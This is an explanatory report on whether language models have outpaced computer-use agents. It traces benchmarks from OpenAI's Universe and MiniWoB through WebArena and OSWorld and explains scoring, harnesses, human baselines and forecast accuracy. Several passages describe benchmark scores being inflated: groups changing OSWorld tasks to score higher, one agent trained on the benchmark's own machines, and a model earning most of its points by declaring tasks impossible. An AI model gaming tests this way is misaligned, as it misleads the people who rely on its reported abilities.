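# Whether language models have advanced faster than computer-use agents, and what that means for AI forecasts

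## What is being compared: language tasks and computer tasks

A language model is a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to answer questions and follow instructions. Recent models can also read images. A computer-use agent is a language model run in a loop on a computer. It receives a picture of the screen, outputs a click or some typing, and repeats this with a new picture until it stops. For several years, the ability to answer questions and the ability to operate a computer did not seem to advance together, even though the same model can do both.

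On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it working with Anthropic's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the check the next day. Five months earlier XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, had published *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which contains 108 computer jobs that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. One is filing an expense claim from a messy collection of receipts. The best agent the group tested, also a Claude model, finished 20.6% of the jobs.

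This is a loose comparison. The proof is a single success that became news because it succeeded, and a professional mathematician worked with the model. The 20.6% is an average over every job in the set, with the agent working largely on its own. Five months is also a long time in this field. Whether language models advanced faster than computer-use agents, and whether a lag in computer use helps forecast more general abilities, depends a good deal on which results one compares.

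### One question, one answer

A question in the style of GSM8K, a well-known set of school arithmetic problems, might ask how much twelve pens cost if they are sold at three for $2. The model reads the question, writes out some working and gives an answer. A script compares that answer with the correct one, 8, and gives one point or none. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this outcome-based evaluation and includes much harder tests in the same category, such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and coding tests that run the model's program against prepared checks.

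In a language task, even a hard question stays the same whatever the model writes while working on it. If the model makes a mistake in the second line of its working, it can correct it in the fifth with no lasting harm.

### The agent loop

In a software task, the model controls the computer through a separate program. The model outputs a request, such as a left click at the point 512 pixels across and 742 down. The program carries out the click and returns the result, usually with a new screenshot. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers, calls this cycle the "agent loop". The loop ends when the model replies without requesting another action, or when the program reaches its limit on the number of rounds.

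Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, the paper behind the best-known test of short desktop tasks, write the loop down as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step *t* the computer is in a state *s*ₜ, which covers every file, window and setting. The agent receives only an observation *o*ₜ, typically the screenshot, and outputs an action *a*ₜ. The computer then moves to a new state,

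*s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ),

where *T* stands for whatever the software does in response, and the agent receives *o*ₜ₊₁. After the last step a reward function assigns a number between 0 and 1. Besides the mouse and keyboard actions there are three special ones: WAIT, DONE and FAIL, the last for tasks that the agent judges impossible. (Some of the tasks are impossible on purpose.)

The most important part of the name is "partially observable." For example, a slide that has scrolled out of view is still part of the state *s*ₜ but is missing from the observation *o*ₜ, so the agent has to remember it or scroll back to it.

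### Duplicating two slides

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed OSWorld task by task. One task starts with a presentation open in LibreOffice Impress, a free alternative to PowerPoint, and the instruction "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please."

We can call those slides A and B. One plausible way to do the task is to scroll to the bottom of the slide panel, click A, choose Duplicate Slide from the menu, do the same for B, check the result and stop. This would take a person well under a minute, but something can go wrong at each step.

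A computer-use agent has to read the screen, and it can miss things it needs. In a long presentation, the last slides may be below the visible part of the thumbnail panel. An agent that mistakes the lowest visible thumbnail for the last slide will work on the wrong slides, even if it does everything else correctly. Small details can also be lost when a screenshot is shrunk before the model receives it. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the example of a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a very high-resolution display, which shrinks to about 5 pixels when the screenshot is reduced to 1280 by 720. The model also receives only a series of still images, which Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* (October 2024) compares to a flipbook, so it misses a notification that appears and disappears between two screenshots.

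The agent must next choose its actions, and the instruction for the slide task doesn't specify the order of the copies. According to LibreOffice's help pages, Duplicate Slide inserts the copy directly after the current slide, so duplicating A and then B gives A, A, B, B. The person asking may well have wanted A, B, A, B. If the checking script expects that order, an agent can make every click correctly and still fail. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a variant of the benchmark that lets agents call software functions directly, includes a slide task that specifies the order A, B, A, B. In the run shown in the paper, the agent issued the duplicate command four times to get two copies into place. Those commands didn't use the mouse, so inaccurate clicking cannot explain the extra attempts.

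Then the click has to land. The model gives coordinates in the pixels of the screenshot, and if the screenshot is smaller than the real screen, the surrounding program must scale them back up:

*x*(screen) = *x*(model) × screen width ÷ screenshot width,

and likewise for the height. Suppose the screen is 1920 by 1080 and the screenshot 1280 by 720. The factor is 1.5, so a menu item at (200, 300) in the picture sits at (300, 450) on the screen. If the programmer forgets the multiplication, the mouse lands 100 pixels too far left and 150 too high, every time in the same direction. To anyone watching, this looks like a model that cannot aim.

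Last, the agent has to check whether its action worked, such as whether a menu opened. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot and assess the outcome after each step. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

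Checking matters so much because errors compound. Suppose each action succeeds 95% of the time (an invented figure) and the agent never repairs a mistake. It then completes a six-action task, about the median length for OSWorld, 0.95⁶ or 74% of the time, and a thirty-action task 21% of the time. An agent that notices and undoes its mistakes can still finish the task, so two agents that are equally accurate on each action can get very different scores.

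### What a score depends on

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. OSWorld has 369 tasks, though XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* website allows teams to leave out eight that rely on Google Drive. Scores depend mostly on the state of the machine when the agent finishes, rather than on the steps it took. For the slide task, a script would inspect the finished presentation.

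Such scripts can be too strict or too lax. One task asks the agent to zoom out of a spreadsheet "a little bit", and Epoch AI found that the script accepts any reduction, down to an unreadable 10%. End-state scoring also gives a zero both to an agent that fails at the first step of a long task and to one that fails at the ninth, so Wang and colleagues built a benchmark that scores intermediate steps.

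The human baseline is the score people got on the same benchmark, under stated conditions. Xie and colleagues tested computer science students who had basic software skills but had never seen the tasks or the particular programs. The students completed about 72% of the tasks, a level that agents have since passed. "Human level" here means that of a capable newcomer, since someone who edits images for a living would presumably have done better on the image-editing tasks.

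A harness is the program that connects a model to a benchmark and supplies the model's instructions, tools, memory and step limit. It also does the coordinate scaling described above. Some harnesses combine two models, one to plan and one to place the clicks. Dong and colleagues point out that the same model can look competent in one harness and helpless in another, because the harness determines what the model can see and do. A published score therefore measures the model and harness together, even when the headline mentions only the model.

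Code tools complicate the comparison more than any other part of the harness. They let an agent run commands or scripts instead of clicking through the graphical interface, the windows and buttons that a person sees. In one OSWorld task, the agent must fill every blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value of the cell above it. A person would do this by clicking and dragging, but an agent can write a few lines of Python and still pass the checking script. Epoch AI estimates that nearly half of OSWorld's tasks need little or no use of the graphical interface. An agent can therefore improve at "computer use" by getting better at writing code, which is usually counted as a language task.

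A benchmark is saturated when top systems score so high that it no longer separates them. This can happen below 100%, since most benchmarks contain some broken tasks. For example, the testing firm Artificial Analysis built a set of 52 office tasks but found the leading models too close together to rank, so it published its findings instead, as *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026). Saturation applies only to the particular tasks tested. On OSWorld, it means that agents can do short, realistic jobs in common open-source programs, but it doesn't show how well they would handle an afternoon's work.

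### Four ways to be ahead

People who write that language has outpaced computer use may mean any of four things. The first is *level*, that models score higher, relative to people, on language tests than on computer tests. The second is *length*, that the language tasks models complete would take a person longer than the computer tasks they complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures length as a time horizon, the length of task at which a system succeeds half the time. The third is *speed*, that scores are improving faster on language tests, and the fourth is *date*, that models matched people earlier on language tests.

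These can come apart. The numbers below are invented.

| Year | Language test (people score 90%) | Computer test (people score 70%) | Time horizon, language | Time horizon, computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 20 min | 1 min |
| 2 | 88% | 45% | 40 min | 3 min |
| 3 | 89% | 72% | 60 min | 8 min |
| 4 | 91% | 80% | 90 min | 15 min |

In year 2, language models score 2 points below people on their test, while computer-use agents score 25 points below people on theirs. But computer use is improving faster and matches people in year 3, a year before language does. So in year 2 the claim about level is true, but the claims about speed and date are false. The claim about length is true in all four years. Even in year 4, when scores on both tests are above the human baseline, the language tasks that models can do are six times as long as the computer tasks that agents can do.

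Comparing speed takes extra care because test scores have a ceiling. The language test in the table had only 20 points left to gain after year 1, so its score was bound to rise more slowly whatever the models were learning. Time horizons have no such ceiling, and by that measure computer use also grows faster in this example, by a factor of 15 compared with 4.5 for language tasks. Someone who looked only at the year 2 scores would predict a long wait for computer use, and would be wrong about the short tasks within a year.

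### Scoring a forecast

A capability forecast is a dated statement about what AI systems will be able to do by a later time, in terms that someone else can check. "By 31 December next year, an agent will score at least 60% on this version of this benchmark" nearly meets this definition, though a careful forecaster would also specify whether the agent may use code tools and who has to run the test. "Agents will soon handle office errands" is too vague to check.

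The error in a single-number forecast is the difference between the forecast and the result. A forecaster who predicted 40% when the result was 55% was 15 points too low. The direction of the error is worth recording because forecasters who all miss in the same direction have probably made the same mistake. Errors in date forecasts can be measured the same way, in months or years. If the predicted date has passed and the event still hasn't happened, the forecast was too early, but we can't yet tell by how much.

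The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave an 80% chance that an agent would reach the 60% threshold scores 0.04 if one does and 0.64 if none does. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25 each time. One bad score proves little, since events with an 80% chance should fail to happen one time in five. Over many forecasts, one can also check calibration, which means checking whether about 80% of the events that a forecaster gave an 80% chance occurred.

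## Computer control before and after GPT-4, 2016 to 2023

Researchers began building computer-use agents years before language models could follow instructions. On 5 December 2016, six years before ChatGPT, OpenAI released *Universe*, a platform for training agents on games, websites and ordinary programs through the interface that people use. The agent received the pixels of a 1024 by 768 screen over a remote-desktop connection and sent back key presses and mouse actions. Because this required no access to a program's code, almost any software could in principle become a training task.

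The first release of OpenAI's Universe had about a thousand environments, mostly small browser games. It also included 80 tasks on miniature web pages, called Mini World of Bits or MiniWoB, which ranged from clicking a button to replying to a contact in a simulated email program. OpenAI hoped that agents would one day manage people's email and calendars, but said solving all of Universe was far beyond the methods of the time.

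### Learning from clicks

The main method was reinforcement learning. An agent tries actions, receives a reward at some point, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to a high one. Its policy π(*a*|*s*) gives the probability of each action *a* in each state *s*. After an attempt, a simple version of the method adjusts the policy, for each action in the attempt, in proportion to

(*R* − *b*) ∇ log π(*a*|*s*),

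where *R* is the reward for the attempt and *b* is the reward the agent has come to expect. The second factor is the direction of change that makes the action more probable. An attempt that goes better than usual therefore makes its actions more likely next time, and one that goes worse makes them less likely.

Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, used a rule of this kind in part of their system and explained why web tasks are so hard for it. An agent received +1 at the end of an attempt if it had done everything correctly and −1 otherwise, so ticking five of six required boxes received the same −1 as clicking on blank space. If an agent has only ever failed, *R* and *b* are both −1, the difference is zero and the agent learns nothing.

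An agent that clicks at random could succeed very rarely on a MiniWoB task that takes several clicks. A MiniWoB page is 160 by 210 pixels, or 33,600 in all. If each button were 40 by 20 pixels (an invented size), a random click would hit a given button about once in 42 tries, and six random clicks would hit six buttons in the right order about once in 5.5 billion attempts. OpenAI described the standard training of the day as tens of millions of trials, which would very probably contain no success.

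Games supply rewards far more often. In Pong, every rally ends in a point, and OpenAI's starter agent learned in an hour to win by 17 points in a game to 21. People playing the same sped-up version lost by 11. On some browser tasks, though, reinforcement learning ran into what OpenAI called difficult exploration problems. OpenAI overcame these by training the agent to copy recorded human actions, a method called behavioural cloning.

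In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) tried to extend this approach to real websites. Crowdworkers wrote questions and recorded themselves answering them with a keyboard and mouse, and the researchers saved the web traffic so that agents could practise on offline copies of the sites. The agents managed a range of the tasks, but the paper concluded that "the gap between agents and humans remains large" (quoted in The Decoder, *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*).

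Liu and colleagues simplified the problem by letting the agent click only on listed page elements and type only text from the instruction, and they kept the 40 MiniWoB tasks that could be done this way. They used 3 to 10 demonstrations per task to extract rough recipes, such as "click an email title, click Forward, type an address, click Send", and the agent explored only sequences that fitted a recipe. Success on an email inbox task was 99%, compared with 43% for cloning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. Success was still 0% on a task that required acting on every matching post in a social media feed, which took up to 12 steps. They also noticed that the ordinary agents tended to press Submit before ticking all the boxes, or to tick and untick the same box repeatedly.

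OpenAI eventually abandoned Universe in favour of Retro, a library of video games.

### 6,300 hours of demonstrations

Liu and colleagues had added harder tasks to the set, which became known as MiniWoB++. In February 2022, a team at the AI company DeepMind matched the average human score on it. *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers* (Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues, 2022) combined cloning and reinforcement learning, as earlier work had, but used far more human data. The team paid 77 people to record 2.4 million demonstrations of 104 tasks, about 6,300 hours. Shi and colleagues had collected 17 hours, and agents that only copied those recordings solved just 5% more tasks than an agent acting at random.

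When Humphreys and colleagues used only a thousandth of their demonstration data, about six hours, it gave no significant gain over reinforcement learning alone. Scores kept rising as they added data, up to the full dataset. In this case, a company could fix the shortage of training data with money, but people later cited the same shortage as a reason to expect slow progress on real software.

The tasks were short. Dividing the hours by the demonstrations gives about nine seconds each. *From Pixels to UI Actions* (2023), which reused the recordings for 59 of the tasks, counted an average of about three steps per demonstration. The agent rarely had to compose text, because the environment supplied a list of phrases it might need to type. It also relied heavily on the page's underlying code, which listed every element and its text. Performance fell by 75% without that code, and by much less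 without the screenshot.

The "human-level" result was also an average across tasks, and the agent scored zero on two of them. One was a memory game in which it missed some of the flashes because it looked at the screen only about twice a second. The other involved finding and deleting a file from a command line, which most of the human participants also had to learn. The agent did far better than people at clicking on moving items, but most likely because network lag had handicapped the people.

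### Why Universe came too early

Andrej Karpathy, who worked on Universe and co-wrote World of Bits, discussed Universe with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He called the project "way too early", so early that OpenAI shouldn't have been working on it. He said an agent that presses keys and clicks at random finds rewards too seldom to learn from them and uses an enormous amount of computing. The early agents lacked the knowledge that a neural network picks up when it trains on large amounts of text. Developers now train computer-use agents on top of a language model, and in his view the language model had to come first.

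This is hindsight from someone who took part, but the MiniWoB results support the point about rewards. The claim that a language model had to come first is only partly right. Humphreys and colleagues reached the human average without a pretrained language model, using a network with a fixed vocabulary of 370 words. But they needed an average of 60 hours of demonstrations per task, for tasks that take a few seconds each. Skills carried over between tasks, so a new task might have needed fewer demonstrations. Even so, it's hard to see how anyone could have recorded enough of them to cover ordinary office software. Pretraining gives a language model some information about what forwarding an email involves before it is trained on any demonstrations.

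OpenAI later returned to the idea. According to The Decoder, Casey Chu, who worked on its ChatGPT agent, traced that project back to about 2017 and said its computer-use part was codenamed "World of Bits 2".

### GPT-4's exam results

By 2023 the language model had arrived. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March of that year, along with its scores on dozens of exams written for people. These are some of the results in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023):

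| Exam | GPT-4's score | Percentile among test-takers, by OpenAI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal (graduate school admission) | 169 / 170 | 99th |
| Uniform Bar Exam (US lawyers' licence) | 298 / 400 | 90th |
| SAT Math (college admission) | 700 / 800 | 89th |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 163 | 88th |
| GRE Writing | 4 / 6 | 54th |
| AP English Literature (advanced high school) | 2 / 5 | 8th to 22nd |
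| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 30 / 150 | 6th to 12th |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | rating of 392 | below 5th |

Most attention went to the top half of this table, but the bottom half shows that GPT-4 was far from uniformly good at language tasks, let alone mathematics or programming.

At least one person had anticipated the bar exam result. In December 2022 Daniel Martin Katz, a law professor, tested the earlier GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice part, which it failed. According to Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Just the Beginning*, he predicted that a language model might well pass that part within 18 months. GPT-4 passed it about three months later, along with the written parts.

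Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that OpenAI had given no source for GPT-4's 90th-percentile score, and that the figure fitted charts from the February sitting of the Illinois exam. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. GPT-4 scored at about the 68th percentile against July test-takers and about the 62nd against first-time test-takers. Among those who passed, it was at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays. Martínez also questioned how the essays had been graded. The researchers behind the original test rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

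Much of this dispute is about whom to compare GPT-4 with. Martínez's comparison group seems better to me than one made up largely of people who had already failed once. The multiple-choice score is better supported, since he reproduced it himself. On that part alone, he put GPT-4 at the 69th percentile among people who passed the exam.

### The same model on the web

Four months after GPT-4's release, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested it on everyday web tasks in *WebArena*. They built working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and the administration pages of an online store, and added tools such as a map and a copy of Wikipedia. They chose these kinds of site after reviewing about 200 examples from their own browser histories. They ran everything on their own machines and could reset it to the same starting state, so agents would not encounter changed pages or CAPTCHAs.

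The benchmark has 812 tasks, made by filling in the blanks of 241 templates. In one task, the agent must find out when the user last bought shampoo, and in another it must delete a scammer's reviews. In a longer task, it must find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plan a route between them on the map and write the route into a file on the code site. Scripts compare the agent's answer with a reference or inspect the site, for instance to check that a post is in the right forum. For some answers, GPT-4 judges whether the agent's wording means the same as the reference.

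Five computer science graduate students tried 170 of the tasks, each from a different template. They completed 78.24%, averaging 110 seconds per task. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the full set.

The multiple-choice part of the bar exam allows six hours for 200 questions, or 108 seconds each. GPT-4 did better on these questions than most successful candidates, but it failed about six in seven WebArena tasks, which take a person about as long. Task length doesn't explain the difference, at least in this comparison. METR later included WebArena in its comparison of task lengths across domains.

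Difficulty seeing the page or clicking in the right place doesn't explain GPT-4's low score either. Zhou and colleagues gave it each page as a text outline in which every button and link had a number, so to press "Add to Cart" it only had to write "click" and the right number. The instructions told it to stop if a task was impossible, as a few were, and it wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. Removing that instruction raised its overall score from 11.70% to 14.41%, the headline figure, but reduced the share of impossible tasks it correctly identified from 78% to 44%.

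GPT-4 was inconsistent even on nearly identical tasks. It solved every version of the task for only four of the 61 templates that Zhou and colleagues examined. For example, copying one named code project to the user's account could be easy, while copying all of Facebook's projects meant repeating the same operation many times. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the models could not actively explore a site or recover from mistakes, which multiple-choice questions don't require.

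I would still be cautious about treating the two results as evidence of a fixed difference between language and action. OpenAI found that GPT-4's exam ability came mostly from its initial training on text, which is full of questions and answers. For WebArena, GPT-4 was given a description of the browser, some rules and two worked examples. Its 14% score shows how much of its ability carried over to web tasks with little help, but is weaker evidence of how quickly agents could improve once developers trained models for such work.

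### WebArena in 2026

The best listed score on WebArena rose by 60 points in about three years. The top entry on Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* in 2026 was WebTactix, an agent running on the Chinese model DeepSeek v3.2, at 74.3%, which was 4 points short of the students' 78.24%. Two other agents scored above 71%. Wizwand's *Autonomous Web Navigation on WebArena 812 tasks*, another list of scores, puts OpenAI's earlier Operator agent at 58.1%.

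A gap of 4 points is too small to mean much here. The students did only 170 of the tasks, and many of the scores on Steel.dev's *WebArena* page come from a public community source and were produced with different harnesses. Some of the original scoring checks were also faulty. *WebArena Verified*, a 2025 audit of all 812 tasks, repaired them and clarified ambiguous instructions, so scores on the repaired version aren't directly comparable with the old ones. By October 2026 the repaired version had problems too. *Web$hell* (2026) left out 23 tasks because the Wikipedia copy they depend on could no longer be downloaded.

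Not every agent did as well as the leaders. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), people reviewed an agent's work on a 165-task subset. With a limit of 25 steps, the agent completed 57 tasks (35%) in one setup and 63 (38%) in another.

Researchers have meanwhile made the test harder. *WebArena-Pro*, from 2026, has 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted sites, and some require the agent to understand audio or video. The best agent in its first results, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 37.0% of the tasks within 50 steps. Google has since released stronger models.

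## OSWorld: from 12% to above the human baseline

WebArena tested agents only in a web browser. In April 2024, nine months later, Xie and colleagues released OSWorld, which tests agents on a complete desktop computer. It became the usual measure of progress in computer use. The best score rose from 12% to 90% by July 2026, passing the human baseline of 72.36% in late 2025. Most of that rise came from better agents, but the benchmark and the testing conditions also changed.

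### 369 tasks on an Ubuntu desktop

Each task runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer, with Ubuntu Linux. The tasks involve Chrome, the email program Thunderbird, the video player VLC, the code editor VS Code, the image editor GIMP, and LibreOffice's programs for documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Of the 369 tasks, 268 need a single application and 101 need several. Xie and colleagues found many of the tasks in forums, tutorials and how-to sites, and adapted 84 from earlier benchmarks. Most evaluations leave out the eight Google Drive tasks and run the other 361.

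Before the agent starts, a setup program restores a saved copy of the machine, downloads files and opens the relevant programs, so a task often begins in the middle of someone's work. The checking script depends on the task. To see whether an agent has deleted Amazon's cookies, for example, the script reads the cookies left in the browser. Nine students spent about 1,800 hours building the set, which has 134 checking functions.

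Thirty of the 369 tasks are impossible, usually because the user asks for a feature the program doesn't have. An agent that always chose FAIL would therefore score 8.1%.

### The first scores

The best agent in April 2024, GPT-4, scored 12.24%. It worked from a text list of the elements on the screen and their positions, with a limit of 15 steps. When Xie and colleagues gave models only screenshots, the best one, Google's Gemini Pro Vision, scored 5.80%, less than an agent would have scored by giving up on every task.

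Giving up did inflate at least one later score. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, a 2025 paper, reports a test of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model passed 86.7% of the impossible tasks and 4.4% of the others, for an overall score of 11.1%. Nearly two thirds of its points came from the impossible tasks.

GPT-4's results also varied widely by type of task. It passed about 27% of the tasks in GIMP and VS Code, but under 4% of those in LibreOffice and 3% of those that needed several applications. People scored between 70% and 75% in every category. Xie and colleagues found that the agents clicked in the wrong places, repeated actions, got stuck when an unexpected window appeared and had little knowledge of particular programs.

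These people were computer science students new to the software. Half of the tasks took them less than 112 seconds, though a good number took 15 minutes or more. Xie and colleagues also tested people under the same conditions on 100 WebArena tasks, and they completed 88%, ten points more than the students in WebArena's own study. A human baseline evidently depends a lot on who takes the test and which tasks they get, so a lead of a few points over one shouldn't count for much.

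### The 2025 repair

Some of OSWorld's tasks broke because the live websites they used changed. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes a car-rental site that added CAPTCHAs and an internet speed test that removed the export button a task relied on. Other tasks had been faulty from the start. The researchers had marked a request to customise the background in VS Code as impossible, but agents did it by installing an extension. Another task required agents to join two data files but didn't specify how to handle the header rows, so several results were reasonable.

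About ten people spent two months working through more than 300 reported problems. They also moved the benchmark to cloud machines, which cut a full run from over ten hours to minutes, and offered to run other groups' agents themselves. Until then, each group had tested its own agent, and some had changed tasks to get higher scores. The lab released the repaired benchmark as OSWorld-Verified on 28 July 2025, though many people still call it "OSWorld".

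The lab reported that it had mainly changed the checking scripts and edited instructions only where necessary. Epoch AI later audited the benchmark and found that the update had also changed most of the instructions, and that the lab had changed another 10% since. It warned that such repairs can make agents appear to improve when only the test has changed.

Results from both versions give a rough idea of the size of this effect. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) lists several scores from just before the repair, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of XLANG Lab's official results, lists scores for the same models afterwards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 28% to 35.6% with a limit of 100 steps. Agent S2, an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5, rose from 41.4% to 45.8% with a limit of 50. Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed, scoring 42.2% before the repair and,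 afterwards, 43.9% with 50 steps and 41.4% with 100. The repair may have added up to eight points to some agents' scores, a small part of a rise of nearly 80.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The dated scores below come mainly from Yutori's copy of the official results and from Steel.dev, which collects scores that developers announce. The figure for the end of 2024 is the least certain. Simular (2025), the company behind Agent S2, later put the best score of that time at around 20%, while Abhyankar and colleagues list a score of 24.6% for UI-TARS, which the Chinese company ByteDance described in January 2025.

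| Date | System | Score | Version | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | 12.24% | Original | Text list of screen elements, 15 steps |
| End of 2024 | Best agents | about 20–25% | Original | Various |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | 38.1% | Original | OpenAI's own; 32.6% with 50 steps |
| August 2025 | CoAct-1 | 60.8% | Verified | Several models, code tools, 150 steps |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | Verified | Official framework, 100 steps, average of 4 runs |
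| October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 69.9% | Verified | Code tools, 100 steps, best of 10 attempts |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.6% | Verified | Code tools, 100 steps, best of 10 attempts |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | Verified | OpenAI's own, screenshots |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% | Verified | Anthropic's revised harness, 100 steps, average of 5 runs |
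| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | Verified | Code tools, 100 steps, one run |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Verified | Official results, no code tools, 100 steps, one run |

Through its product Operator, OpenAI offered its first model trained to use a graphical interface. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the model as combining GPT-4o's vision with reinforcement learning, which the developers now applied to a model that could already read. Progress was especially fast in 2025. Techzine's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 can code autonomously for 30 hours* notes that Sonnet 4.5 scored 19 points higher on OSWorld than the model Anthropic had released four months earlier.

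Simular announced in December 2025 that its Agent S3 was the first to pass the human baseline. That may be true of the official results, but Steel.dev lists an agent called OSAgent at 76.26% in October 2025. Its developer, The AGI Company, had trained it partly on OSWorld's own virtual machines, which makes its score harder to compare with the others. Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model, passed the baseline without such training in February 2026, scoring 72.7%. When Steel.dev checked its entries in October 2026, the top score was 86.1%, by Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, so the 90.2% from July still appears to be the highest.

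### One model, several scores

The harness can change a score as much as a new model can. In the official results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. GPT-4 had only 15 steps in 2024, so part of the rise since then comes from giving agents more steps. But with the same 15 steps and only screenshots, the best score still rose from 5.80% in 2024 to at least 42.9% in October 2025.

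Claude Sonnet 4.6 has three scores from the same year. It scored 72.1% in the official results. When Anthropic tested it again with a corrected zoom tool and a higher limit on output per turn, it scored 78.5%. Inside Pointer Agent, a commercial system that adds code tools, it scored 81.5%. The lowest score is just under the human baseline and the highest is nine points above it, so whether Sonnet 4.6 had reached "human level" depends on which score is used.

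OpenAI's o3 is a more extreme case. It scored 23.0% by itself with 100 steps, and 61.1% as the main model in Agent S3. A model's first score on a new kind of task can be a poor guide to what it can do with suitable software built around it. In this case, that software arrived within only a few months.

### Ten attempts at every task

Agent S3 passed the human baseline by trying each task ten times. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) started from the observation that the same agent often succeeds at a task on one attempt and fails badly on the next.

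The researchers first improved the agent itself. The older Agent S2 had one layer that planned and another that carried out the plan, and it scored 48.8% with GPT-5. Removing the planning layer raised the score to 57.9%, because current models could keep track of a short plan and revise it as they worked. Letting the agent delegate to a second agent that writes code raised it to 62.6%, averaged over ten runs.

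The selection method then works in three stages:

1. The agent attempts the task ten times, each time on a fresh copy of the virtual machine.
2. For every action, a model compares the screenshots from before and after, with the clicked spot marked and enlarged, and writes down what changed. This catches cases such as a click that just missed the Save button.
3. A judge model reads all ten accounts side by side and chooses one attempt. Only that attempt counts towards the score.

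With GPT-5 making all ten attempts, the score rose from 62.6% to 69.9%. The 72.6% needed a second model as well. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 made five attempts each, and Opus 4.5 wrote the accounts. Of the ten-point gain, then, 7.3 points came from choosing among attempts by the same model, and the other 2.7 came with the addition of a model that was better on its own. (Agent S3 with Opus 4.5 scored 66.0% in single attempts.)

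Ten attempts might seem to promise more than that. If every attempt at every task had an independent 62.6% chance of success, at least one in ten would succeed on

1 − 0.374¹⁰ = 99.99%

of the tasks. In reality the ten GPT-5 attempts had mixed outcomes on only 159 of the 361 tasks. The published figures imply that the agent solved about 128 tasks every time and about 74 never. Choosing well can't help with those 74, so even a perfect judge would have stopped at about 80%.

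On 78.4% of the 159 mixed tasks, the judge picked an attempt that the checking script accepted. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues reviewed the remaining 35 choices by hand and found that the judge had chosen wrongly in only 12. In the other 23, the script had rejected a valid solution, a problem that affects agents' scores more generally.

The method is expensive for small tasks. One attempt cost 72 cents and took 15 minutes on average, so ten attempts cost over $7 for tasks that typically took a student about two minutes. All ten attempts must also start from the same state, which is possible in a virtual machine but not in a live email account, where ten attempts at answering a message might send ten replies.

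Agent S3 beat the human baseline by 0.24 points. One task is worth 0.28 points, so one more failure would have put it below the baseline. Single-attempt scores with GPT-5 had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs. December 2025 is therefore a reasonable date for agents matching the students, but the evidence is too weak to show that they had overtaken them.

### What the tasks require

By then Epoch AI had its own doubts about what the scores measured. One of its researchers sorted every task by whether it needed the graphical interface and whether it had serious errors. A second researcher reviewed a random sample, and the published percentages reflect how often the two agreed.

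About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, the window where a user types commands. In one, a user whose word processor has frozen asks how to force-quit it from the command line. Another 30% were meant for the graphical interface, such as filling the blank cells of a spreadsheet, but an agent can do most of the work with scripts.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an agent passed all of that 45% without much clicking. To reach the human baseline, it would then need only

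(72.36 − 45) ÷ 55 = 50%

of the remaining tasks, the ones that really test whether it can operate a screen. To reach 90.2%, it would need 82% of them. This is the worst case, since no agent passes every scripting task. Still, the early scores above 72% leave room for an agent that was fairly poor with a graphical interface, while the scores of mid-2026 leave much less.

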